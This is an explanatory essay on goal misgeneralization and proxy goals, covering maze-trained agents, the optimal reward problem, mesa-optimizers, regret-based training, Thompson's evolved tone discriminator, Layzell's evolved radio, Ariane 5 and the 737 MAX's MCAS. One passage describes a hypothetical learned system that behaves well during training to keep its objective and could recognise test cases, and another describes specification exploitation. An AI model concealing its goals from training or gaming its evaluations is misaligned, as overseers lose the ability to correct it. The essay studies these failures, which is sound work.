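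The model had 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 77.3% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young leave out the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, these figures fall to 79.0% and 71.7%. The order of the stages added little to accuracy, since a version that ignored it reached 87.1%, compared with 87.7% for the full model. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of two-stage agents with about half the error of uniform guessing.

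This is fairly good evidence that people can predict an unintended goal before they see it, at least in a narrow setting. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one family of mazes, and trained each agent only once. They also needed many finished agents to estimate the similarities, and a developer with a single expensive system would not have them. The results suggest that training on the intended goal last is not enough to prevent unintended goals, because it can leave older preferences in place.

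### When the best inner goal is not the score

More episodes help when two goals score too similarly for selection to separate them, but not when a different goal produces a better score than the intended one would. This can happen when a search selects the goal of an agent that then has to learn for itself.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the optimal reward problem. A designer, or evolution, has a fitness function *F* and an agent with a limited lifetime and a particular way of learning. The agent learns from a reward function *r*. The problem is to find

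*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes the average of *F*(*h*),

where *h* is the whole life history of the agent as it learns from *r*, and the average covers the environments it might be born into. One option is to set *r* equal to fitness. The best reward function can't do worse than this, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. It can do better, because a reward can also guide the agent's exploration and make up for weaknesses in how it learns.

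In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box could hold food. When opened, it stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. Once fully open, a box closed with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which gave points according to whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half open or closed. They averaged fitness over 200 environments.

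In one version of the experiment, a life lasted 20,000 steps, but there was no food during the first half. These are the reward functions that led to the most eating, with and without the restriction that reward depend on eating alone:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best one based on eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
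| Hungry, one box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward in any step when a box is half open, so it learns to find and open boxes while they are still empty and is ready when the food arrives. It also runs back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that, so the agent gets more food by moving between them than by waiting. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stay near one box and eat less.

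The best inner goal thus included opening boxes for its own sake, although fitness counted only food. Testing the candidates on more environments of the same kind would make the search more likely to select this goal. But the goal is useful only because opening boxes leads to food in all of those environments. In a world where the boxes were always empty, the same reward would keep the agent opening them instead of looking for food elsewhere. Selection does limit such goals somewhat. Several other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents scored lower because they didn't take the time to eat.

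Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function almost exhaustively. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had earlier used simulated evolution to shape the goals of learning agents. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which was inherited and stayed fixed for life, scored the agent's situation from what it sensed. The action network chose the agent's movements and learned to repeat actions that were followed by a rise in the score. The agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores, trees for shelter and walls. Those that survived and gathered enough energy reproduced, so evolution acted on the goals only through the agents' behavior.

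In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world because the original report included no statistical tests and left out many settings. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping a trial after 2,000 steps if the population hadn't died out. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone, and 864 for agents that moved at random. Inherited goals therefore seem to have helped learning a little, but evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because the trials were too short for it to achieve much. These figures measure only survival, not how closely an evolved evaluation network matched what was really good for the agent.

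In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) looked at that match more directly. They point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which made a good evaluation easy to find. Their own agents received only a four-digit binary code for the state of a world with 16 states and four actions, so evolution had to discover which states were good.

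Selection strongly favours accuracy in such evaluations, since an agent that likes harmful actions tends to leave fewer descendants. In some of the simulations, evaluations became accurate enough for learning to raise fitness. Yet they tended to contain systematic distortions that often improved the agents' behaviour, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. As in the box experiment, an accurate copy of fitness was not always the most useful thing for an agent to learn from. Many of the distortions exploited regularities in a particular world, so there is no reason to expect them to help in a world without those regularities.

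### Goals that nobody made room for

In these experiments, the researchers gave each agent a separate part to hold its goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that a search could also produce an inner goal that nobody planned. They call a learned system a mesa-optimizer if it runs its own search, comparing possible actions or plans by how well they satisfy an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead and compares positions meets this definition, but a table of memorized moves does not, even if it produces the same moves.

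A system that has to handle many situations could store a response to each, but a short procedure for working out responses may take less memory and cope better with new situations. A search that favours compact, widely successful systems might therefore arrive at such a procedure. The search rewards only behaviour, so it doesn't directly determine the procedure's inner objective. Any objective that leads to good behaviour in training can be selected, and those that are simpler or quicker to compute have an advantage.

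Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose inner objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source. Another robot has the objective of reducing the amount of stuff in existence, and cleans because it wrongly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. This robot could stop cleaning as soon as it learned that the dirt still exists, even if its surroundings stayed the same.

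The argument assumes that the task rewards inner search over simpler rules, and that the outer search can find a system that does it. It also assumes that the inner objective is stable enough to guide behaviour in new situations, and that training leaves more than one objective open. The 2019 paper gives reasons to expect these conditions in some advanced systems, but no experiments. Evidence of goal misgeneralization doesn't establish that an agent searches internally, because the CoinRun agent could run to the right without comparing plans. The orderly preferences of Brown and Young's agents don't establish it either, since an agent could be drawn to some features more than others without searching.

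Hubinger and colleagues also consider a system that behaves well in training in order to keep its objective. Such a system would have to care about what happens after training, understand that training could change its objective, and expect training to end. These are much stronger assumptions. If they held, adding distinguishing cases would help little as long as the system could recognize them as part of training.

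### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

For the simpler problem of rare distinguishing cases, an obvious remedy is to make them common. But people often don't know in advance which proxy goal a system will learn, and so don't know which cases to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find them automatically, using regret. The regret of a policy in a given level is

regret = best possible score − the policy's score.

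A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in a maze with the cheese in the corner, and close to the maximum regret in a maze where the cheese is easy to reach but somewhere else. An adversary, a second program that picks training levels with high regret, would therefore pick mazes that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, without needing a description of the proxy goal. Picking levels with low scores would work less well, because it would also favour mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, in which regret is zero because no policy could do better.

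Minimax regret training aims for a policy whose worst regret over all available levels is as small as possible. If policies can see the whole level, at least one is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum then has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so also on average over any mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that such a policy can't misgeneralize its goal, however the mixture changes after training. This guarantee applies to an ideal training method, which real methods only approximate.

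The experiments compared ordinary training, on randomly sampled levels, with training on levels chosen by two kinds of adversary. One stored and replayed the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also made small edits to the stored levels. The experiments used three maze worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Cases that could distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, such as reaching the corner, made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the levels.

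With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing cases. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents failed because the distinguishing cases had too little weight in the average, not only because information was missing, since 10,000 mazes at a rate of 1% would contain about 100 such cases. An adversary can increase their weight by storing a case once and replaying it many times. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese at 1%, and some of the methods did so at lower rates.

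The results depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. In these small worlds, the researchers could calculate the best possible score for each level exactly. With that information, the editing adversary largely prevented goal misgeneralization in all three worlds, at every nonzero rate they tested. Without it, the adversary had to use the best score the agent had ever achieved in a level. In the key world, agents rarely got a high score by luck when chests were scarce, so the levels that mattered most seemed to have little regret, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

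An adversary that only replays levels also can't help if levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one never appear. An adversary that edits levels can help, but only if its edits can create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. People therefore don't have to guess the proxy goal when they use this method, but they still have to build a simulator in which the relevant features can vary.

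It also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels, which people are least likely to have checked. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that seeks high regret could concentrate training on those levels and teach the agent to exploit the error.

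## What happens to an evolved circuit when its surroundings change?

Laboratory conditions can stay constant without anyone intending it, just as the cheese can be in the same corner of every maze in a set. The room stays at about the same temperature, and the chip and nearby equipment stay the same. A search that tests its candidates on real hardware has no reality gap, but it can still produce circuits that depend on these conditions. Researchers have measured what happens to some of these circuits when the conditions change.

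### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson described the best-known example in his 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The search ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid. Each cell exchanged signals only with its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

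The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which alternate between a high and a low voltage. An engineer would normally time the pulses with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor that take a known time to charge, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a chain through all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while a single high pulse of the 10 kHz tone lasts 50 microseconds.

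The search was a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50. The best circuit went unchanged into each new generation, and the other 49 were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave a reading *i* for each tone. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

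fitness = | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz tones) |,

where *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973. Because of the absolute value, it didn't matter which tone produced the high output.

The two constants corrected a measurement bias that favored circuits that merely copied their input. The output of such a circuit is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero, but the integrator read about 0.7% more for a copied 1 kHz tone. When Thompson left the constants out, the search got stuck on copying circuits. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had also failed, because selection needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

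Each evaluation took five seconds, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone only |
| 1,400 | Strange waveforms, mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
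| 3,500 | Correct apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No more spikes, and no visible change up to generation 5,000 |

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication of the experiment that evolved a tone discriminator on a modern chip. The result therefore does not depend on the original chip model, which its manufacturer soon discontinued.

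### Inside the circuit

A logic gate is an amplifier with so much gain that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Gordon and Bentley note in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some designers treat such components as perfect digital gates. This works as long as the designers follow certain rules, chiefly about feedback, in which a gate's output affects its own input. Digital designers let feedback act only at particular instants, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle in between. Thompson's circuit has many feedback loops and no clock.

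Thompson first removed every cell that had no connected path to the output, which left about half of them. A program then searched for the largest set of cells that could be frozen at a constant value without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no path to the output. One of them produced a result that no other cell used, yet freezing that cell made the circuit work much worse.

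Thompson suspected these cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A later analysis by Thompson and Paul Layzell linked them to timing. They all lie on or next to the routes of signals whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as freezing the cells.

The rest of the mechanism is only partly understood. When the input is high, the main feedback loops settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. When the input falls, they start to oscillate, and how they start depends on the pulse's length. Other cells turn that difference into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds. But the two researchers found no activity in the circuit during the pulse, so they could not tell how the circuit tracked its length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*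 (2002), Bird and Layzell suggest an explanation based on parasitic capacitance, the small unintended ability of wires and components to store charge.

### Other silicon and other temperatures

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31.2 °C, its output was a steady 5 volts for any input frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output switched back and forth between the two voltages. The two test tones, at about 10.4 and 1.04 kHz, were well outside this transition.

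Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Warming moved the transition to higher frequencies, and at 43.0 °C the output for the higher tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. Cooling moved the transition to lower frequencies, and at 23.5 °C the output for the lower tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit tolerated a change of several degrees and made occasional errors just beyond that, so Lehman and colleagues overstate its sensitivity when they write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

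Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Another evolved circuit transferred less well to new chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, though it recovered once the chip had cooled. This was a single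 circuit, and its frequency had varied even on the original chip, so the test is weak evidence about how often such transfers fail.

These are capability failures. Thompson's circuit did exactly what he wanted under the conditions of the search, which rules out specification exploitation. It also has no goal in the behavioural sense, because it does nothing to compensate when heat shifts its threshold. Its failure can look like goal misgeneralization because the warm circuit still separates high tones from low ones, but at the wrong frequency.

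### Why digital circuits fail abruptly

Conventional digital circuits, by contrast, usually behave consistently as the temperature changes, until they approach their limits and suddenly fail. This pattern results from their design rules.

Suppose a clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, and the slowest calculation between two ticks takes 7. The circuit stores the result at the tick, so finishing 3 nanoseconds early doesn't affect the output. If heat slows every gate by 40%, the calculation takes 9.8 nanoseconds and the circuit still stores the same result. If the slowdown is 45%, the calculation takes 10.15 nanoseconds, and the circuit can store an unfinished value. Any digit of that value may be wrong, including the first, so the error can be very large. Gates also tolerate small voltage errors. A gate treats a slightly weak high signal as high and sends on a full-strength one, so small disturbances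 disappear instead of adding up.

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains that designers impose constraints such as a global clock to make hardware easy to analyse. These constraints also make the exact delay of each gate irrelevant, within a margin the designer can calculate beforehand. The tone discriminator instead relies on an unidentified physical delay for its timing, so anything that changes that delay shifts the threshold.

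Digital circuits can keep working over a wide range of temperatures. *Implementation of Field Programmable Gate Arrays (FPGAs) in Extremely Cold Environments* (2025) reports that conventional reconfigurable chips worked at temperatures as low as 4 kelvin (−269 °C), although their logic delays became shorter. The engineers had also improved the voltage regulators and other circuitry around the chips, so the result wasn't due to the clocked logic alone.

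When a circuit drifts gradually, anyone watching the output can take the first stray pulses as a warning. Tech Briefs describes a similar case, an evolved logic gate whose spurious response grew as the temperature rose from 27 °C to 180 °C. A clocked circuit can still produce perfect output with only a nanosecond of timing margin left, so its users depend on the designer's calculation of the limit.

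The contrast is partly due to whether a circuit has a clock, rather than whether it was engineered or evolved. Whitley and colleagues also built an oscillator by hand, joining 96 cells into a ring with no clock. On four chips of the same model, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so an engineered circuit that uses gate delays to keep time also varies with the chip. The ring still ran on all four chips, and anyone who understands it can predict that it will, because the signal goes round whatever the exact delays are.

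### Selecting for the worst of four chips

In a 1996 paper, Thompson proposed a remedy that keeps the search free of design rules. Each candidate circuit would be scored on how well it did across about ten chips from different batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then lose points in every evaluation. Thompson warned that this might not succeed, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

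Thompson and Layzell reported an experiment of this kind, on the same two tones, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Silva and Floriano, two computer science students at the University of São Paulo, summarize the method in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (2009). The search tested every candidate on four chips at once. It gave the candidate a score on each chip, much like the earlier one, but subtracted a penalty if the output kept switching during a tone. The candidate's fitness was the lowest of its four scores.

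Using a circuit's lowest score as its fitness, instead of its average, can change which circuit selection keeps. A circuit that scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75, which beats a circuit that scores 0.7 on all four. Under the lowest-score rule, the first circuit's fitness is 0 and the second's is 0.7, so selection keeps the one that works on all four chips. Minimax regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used on their simulated mice, also judges a policy by its worst case.

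This search kept one circuit at a time, made three random changes to it at each step, and undid them if the result was worse. According to Silva and Floriano, the final circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, though nobody could explain exactly how. This supports Thompson's idea that evolved circuits can be robust if they are selected for robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using four chips. The search could also synchronize any cell with a clock, which wasn't possible in the 1996 circuit, so some of the robustness may have come from the clock. Running the same search on one chip, with the clock available, would help separate the two explanations.

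### The evolved radio

Varied tests help only with the conditions that someone thinks to vary. Layzell, who had built a board of programmable switches for evolving circuits, used it to search for an oscillator made from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function as

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|),

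where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, and *f*_min and *f*_max the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds. The constant *k* sets the weight of the frequency term, which is largest for a perfectly steady signal at the target frequency. The strength of the output counted even when it was only noise, because Layzell had found that random networks of transistors almost never oscillate and selection needed something to start from.

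In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably when Layzell checked them with an oscilloscope. They had apparently amplified radio signals that came from nearby computers and were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) called this cheating, and quoted Layzell's reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

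The radio is a case of specification exploitation. The fitness function measured the frequency at the output but had no term for where the signal came from, so the fault was there from the start and did not depend on a change in surroundings. Layzell had guarded against one outside signal by not applying the frequency term below 60 Hz, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation.

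The circuits that did oscillate also had hidden dependencies. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because current had been flowing through it to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. These are capability failures, like the drift of the tone discriminator.

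The soldering iron case also shows how easy such a failure is to misread. After Layzell reloaded the circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron to be on. But it failed when he set the board's switches in a different order while loading it. It probably depended on a charge left by the original switch order, which a small disturbance in the power supply could wipe out. A test on four chips at four temperatures would not have revealed this dependence if every chip had been loaded in the same order.

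## How do deliberately designed systems fail outside their design conditions?

Thompson's tone discriminator and Layzell's oscillators came to depend on conditions that nobody had chosen. Engineered systems also depend on particular conditions, but usually because a designer assumed something about the surroundings, such as the highest speed a vehicle will reach, and left out whatever that assumption made unnecessary. These systems can fail when people use them where the assumption is false, often without knowing that the design relied on it. Official investigators have traced two aerospace disasters to such assumptions. One was a plain breakdown, while the other looks more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

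### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4 caused the failure. The software ran in two identical inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement.

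Before launch, an alignment program in each inertial reference unit worked out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, the program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that launch crews could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

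The program converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload within 80% of its capacity. They believed the three had either physical limits or a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

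The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit keeps working. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, and the backup had failed a fraction of a second before the active one. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

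The loss of Ariane 5 was a capability failure, because the rocket lost its ability to guide itself. The value that overflowed had never come close to its limit on Ariane 4, so years of successful flights gave no sign of the danger. The software worked perfectly up to that limit and then failed completely, like a clocked circuit that runs out of timing margin. Feldt's evolved braking programs had exploited a similar overflow, which the search found almost immediately because it raised their scores.

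### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings already meet the air at a steep angle. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter the nose-up push by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, so that the nose goes down.

MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. If the measured angle then fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. The pilots could stop or reverse its action with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It measured the angle with only one of the aircraft's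 two angle-of-attack sensors.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The crew countered each push until the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. NTSB investigators concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, had torn off that aircraft's sensor vane.

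Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Following guidance from the US aviation regulator, its engineers assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within three seconds, so they rated the hazard "major", the level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse in detail how individual faults could cause the hazard, and it permitted one failure in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have lowered the limit to one in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. From the Lion Air failure, KNKT estimated a rate of about one in a million, which is acceptable for a "major" hazard but not for a "hazardous" one. An estimate from a single failure is rough, but it illustrates how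 the assumption about pilots could determine whether a failure rate was acceptable.

Boeing's tests did little to check that assumption. Its engineers moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator and observed how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading. On the real flights, the reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but used the switches that move the stabilizer only after ten. The day before, a different crew facing the same fault on the same aircraft took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then cut off power to the stabilizer and landed safely.

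Investigators still disagree about how much responsibility the pilots bear. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopia's report blamed only Boeing, while US and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but also considered pilot error a critical factor. In both accounts, the pilots did not do what the safety assessment had assumed.

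Unlike the Ariane software, MCAS kept running as its designers had written it, and it repeatedly drove an otherwise sound aircraft towards the ground. Keeping the measured angle of attack below the threshold matched the intended goal while the sensor was right, but not when it gave a false reading.

### Can a goal that someone wrote by hand misgeneralize?

One view is that when a deliberately designed system fails outside its design conditions, the failure is not goal misgeneralization. A programmer who writes "if the reading exceeds the threshold, push the nose down" specifies the goal directly, and the system follows that rule under all conditions. If the result is bad, the error is in the specification. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but training still produced a different goal. The test that Langosco and colleagues suggest for distinguishing the two failures supports this view. An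 agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward when it fails, but MCAS would have scored perfectly under its written rule on both accident flights. Boeing could fix the problem by correcting the rule, whereas the CoinRun researchers had to change the training levels.

Designed systems can also fail because a designer, like a training process, can turn a correct specification into a proxy goal. Engineers usually work through several layers of specification. For MCAS, the top layer included a certification requirement that the pitch controls must not get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. The next layer was a function that pushes the nose down at steep angles, and the bottom layer was a rule about one sensor's reading. The investigators do not fault the top requirement. The bottom rule was a stand-in for it, and when the sensor failed, following the rule no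 longer served the requirement. Measured against the purpose of the top layer, MCAS performed terribly on the accident flights.

The same argument applies more simply to CoinRun. Suppose a programmer has to write a player for the game. The programmer is correctly told that the player must collect the coin, but sees only levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The programmer might well write a program that runs right and jumps over hazards. Like the trained agent, it would run past a moved coin. Armstrong and colleagues wrote nearly such a program, a script of rightward moves and jumps, although they wrote it as a baseline and knew what it lacked.

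The two answers differ over what counts as the specification. A hand-written goal can depart from the rule in the code only through a bug, but even bug-free code can fail to meet the requirement that the rule was meant to satisfy. Treating the requirement as the specification works equally well for programmed and trained systems, since it means comparing the finished system with what its makers were given at the start. However, the usual definitions of goal misgeneralization cover only learned systems. Shah and colleagues define it for learning algorithms, and Langosco and colleagues for reinforcement learning agents. A hand-written goal therefore cannot misgeneralize in the strict sense, though it can meet the definitions' other conditions, which concern behaviour.

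Even without that restriction, MCAS is not a clear example of goal misgeneralization. It barely had a goal, since it could move only the stabilizer and couldn't lower the angle of attack once the pilots cut the power. It also received false sensor data, whereas the moved coin was visible to the CoinRun agent, which ran past it anyway. A pilot who trusted the same broken sensor might also have pushed the nose down, and nobody would conclude that the pilot wanted the wrong thing. The accidents could therefore be described as capability failures, with MCAS pursuing the right goal based on a false measurement.

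A second source of information would help distinguish the two descriptions. A system that aimed at the true angle would treat disagreement between the sensors as evidence that one was wrong. The captain on the flight before the accident did something similar, comparing the instruments on both sides of the cockpit and handing control to the first officer, whose instruments were reliable. MCAS could not make that comparison because its designers had connected it to only one sensor. Its behaviour fits "lower the reading" at least as well as "lower the angle", but the accidents alone are not enough to determine which description is better.

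### How often are the requirements at fault?

A common view in software safety is that most accidents involving software come from wrong requirements or from conditions the designers didn't assume, rather than from code that violates its requirements. Both disasters fit this view. The Ariane units followed their specification when they shut down, and KNKT found that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor met all certification requirements.

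*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined software errors that engineers found while testing the assembled systems of two space probes, Voyager and Galileo. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers caught all of them before the systems went into use, but not in the earlier stages of development. The totals include dangerous errors of every cause, so they do not show what share began in the requirements.

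That share also depends on how people classify errors. A study that allows one cause per failure could attribute the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket to the code, the requirements or the testing. The code left the conversion unprotected. The project partners had agreed to omit the Ariane 5 trajectory from the specification for the inertial units. Engineers used simulated units instead of real ones in the tests of the complete flight system, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a test with the real units could have revealed the problem.

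Faults in requirements are especially hard to catch because engineers derive tests from those same requirements. The specification for Ariane 5's inertial units omitted the rocket's trajectory, so nobody tested the units on that trajectory. Evolutionary search has a similar weakness because an evaluator cannot penalize a fault that its author left out of the score. Engineers also cannot finish the requirements before they start. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) argues that for complicated systems such as spacecraft, people continue to discover requirements after the system is in use.

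### Safety margins

Engineers use safety margins to protect against unknown errors in their assumptions. A margin is the difference between what a system can withstand and the most that its designers expect it to face. A bridge that can carry three times the heaviest expected load will survive twice that load, whatever the reason for the extra weight.

A margin that is generous under the expected conditions can be too small under others. Suppose the unprotected Ariane number had reached at most 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the 32,767 limit. If the number grew in proportion to horizontal speed, Ariane 5's fivefold increase in speed would have taken it to 50,000, far over the limit. The real figures may have been different, but a threefold margin would be too small for a fivefold increase.

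Keeping one safety margin can also mean giving up another. The Ariane engineers limited the processor's workload to 80% to guard against overload, and they stayed within that limit partly by leaving three variables unprotected against unexpected numbers.

MCAS lost much of its safety margin during development. The original design could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° per activation, so reaching the 4.2° nose-down limit would have taken seven uncorrected activations. After low-speed flight tests, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5°, and two activations became enough. KNKT reports that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard covered only the 0.6° version, but the NTSB states that pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating. Even if they did, Boeing had not considered the effect of repeated activations without adequate correction, where the larger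 movement matters most.

### Wings tuned to one condition

A margin usually has a drawback, such as added weight or processing time, and brings no benefit while conditions stay as expected. An optimizer that tests a design only under expected conditions will therefore tend to remove the margin. Designers can make the same mistake, but a search can remove margins much more thoroughly.

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a gradient-based search to reshape a wing section to reduce its drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of lift that has to rise when an aircraft flies more slowly. He had designed the original section by traditional methods for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The first result was too thin to build, so he added requirements for thickness and other features. With 40 free parameters, the search then cut drag by 13% at the chosen condition. At almost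 any other condition, the new section was no better than the hand-designed one, and often worse.

Air flowing over such a wing separates from the surface at one point and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble of slow air that causes drag. The search had added a small bump to fill the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble. At higher lift, the flow over the wing became turbulent too early, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

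Drela then scored the wing at more conditions, and each one produced another bump:

| Lift conditions scored | Free parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | One bump, with an improvement over a very narrow range |
| 2 | 60 | Two bumps, with higher drag away from both conditions |
| 6 | 90 | Six bumps, with much smaller penalties between conditions |

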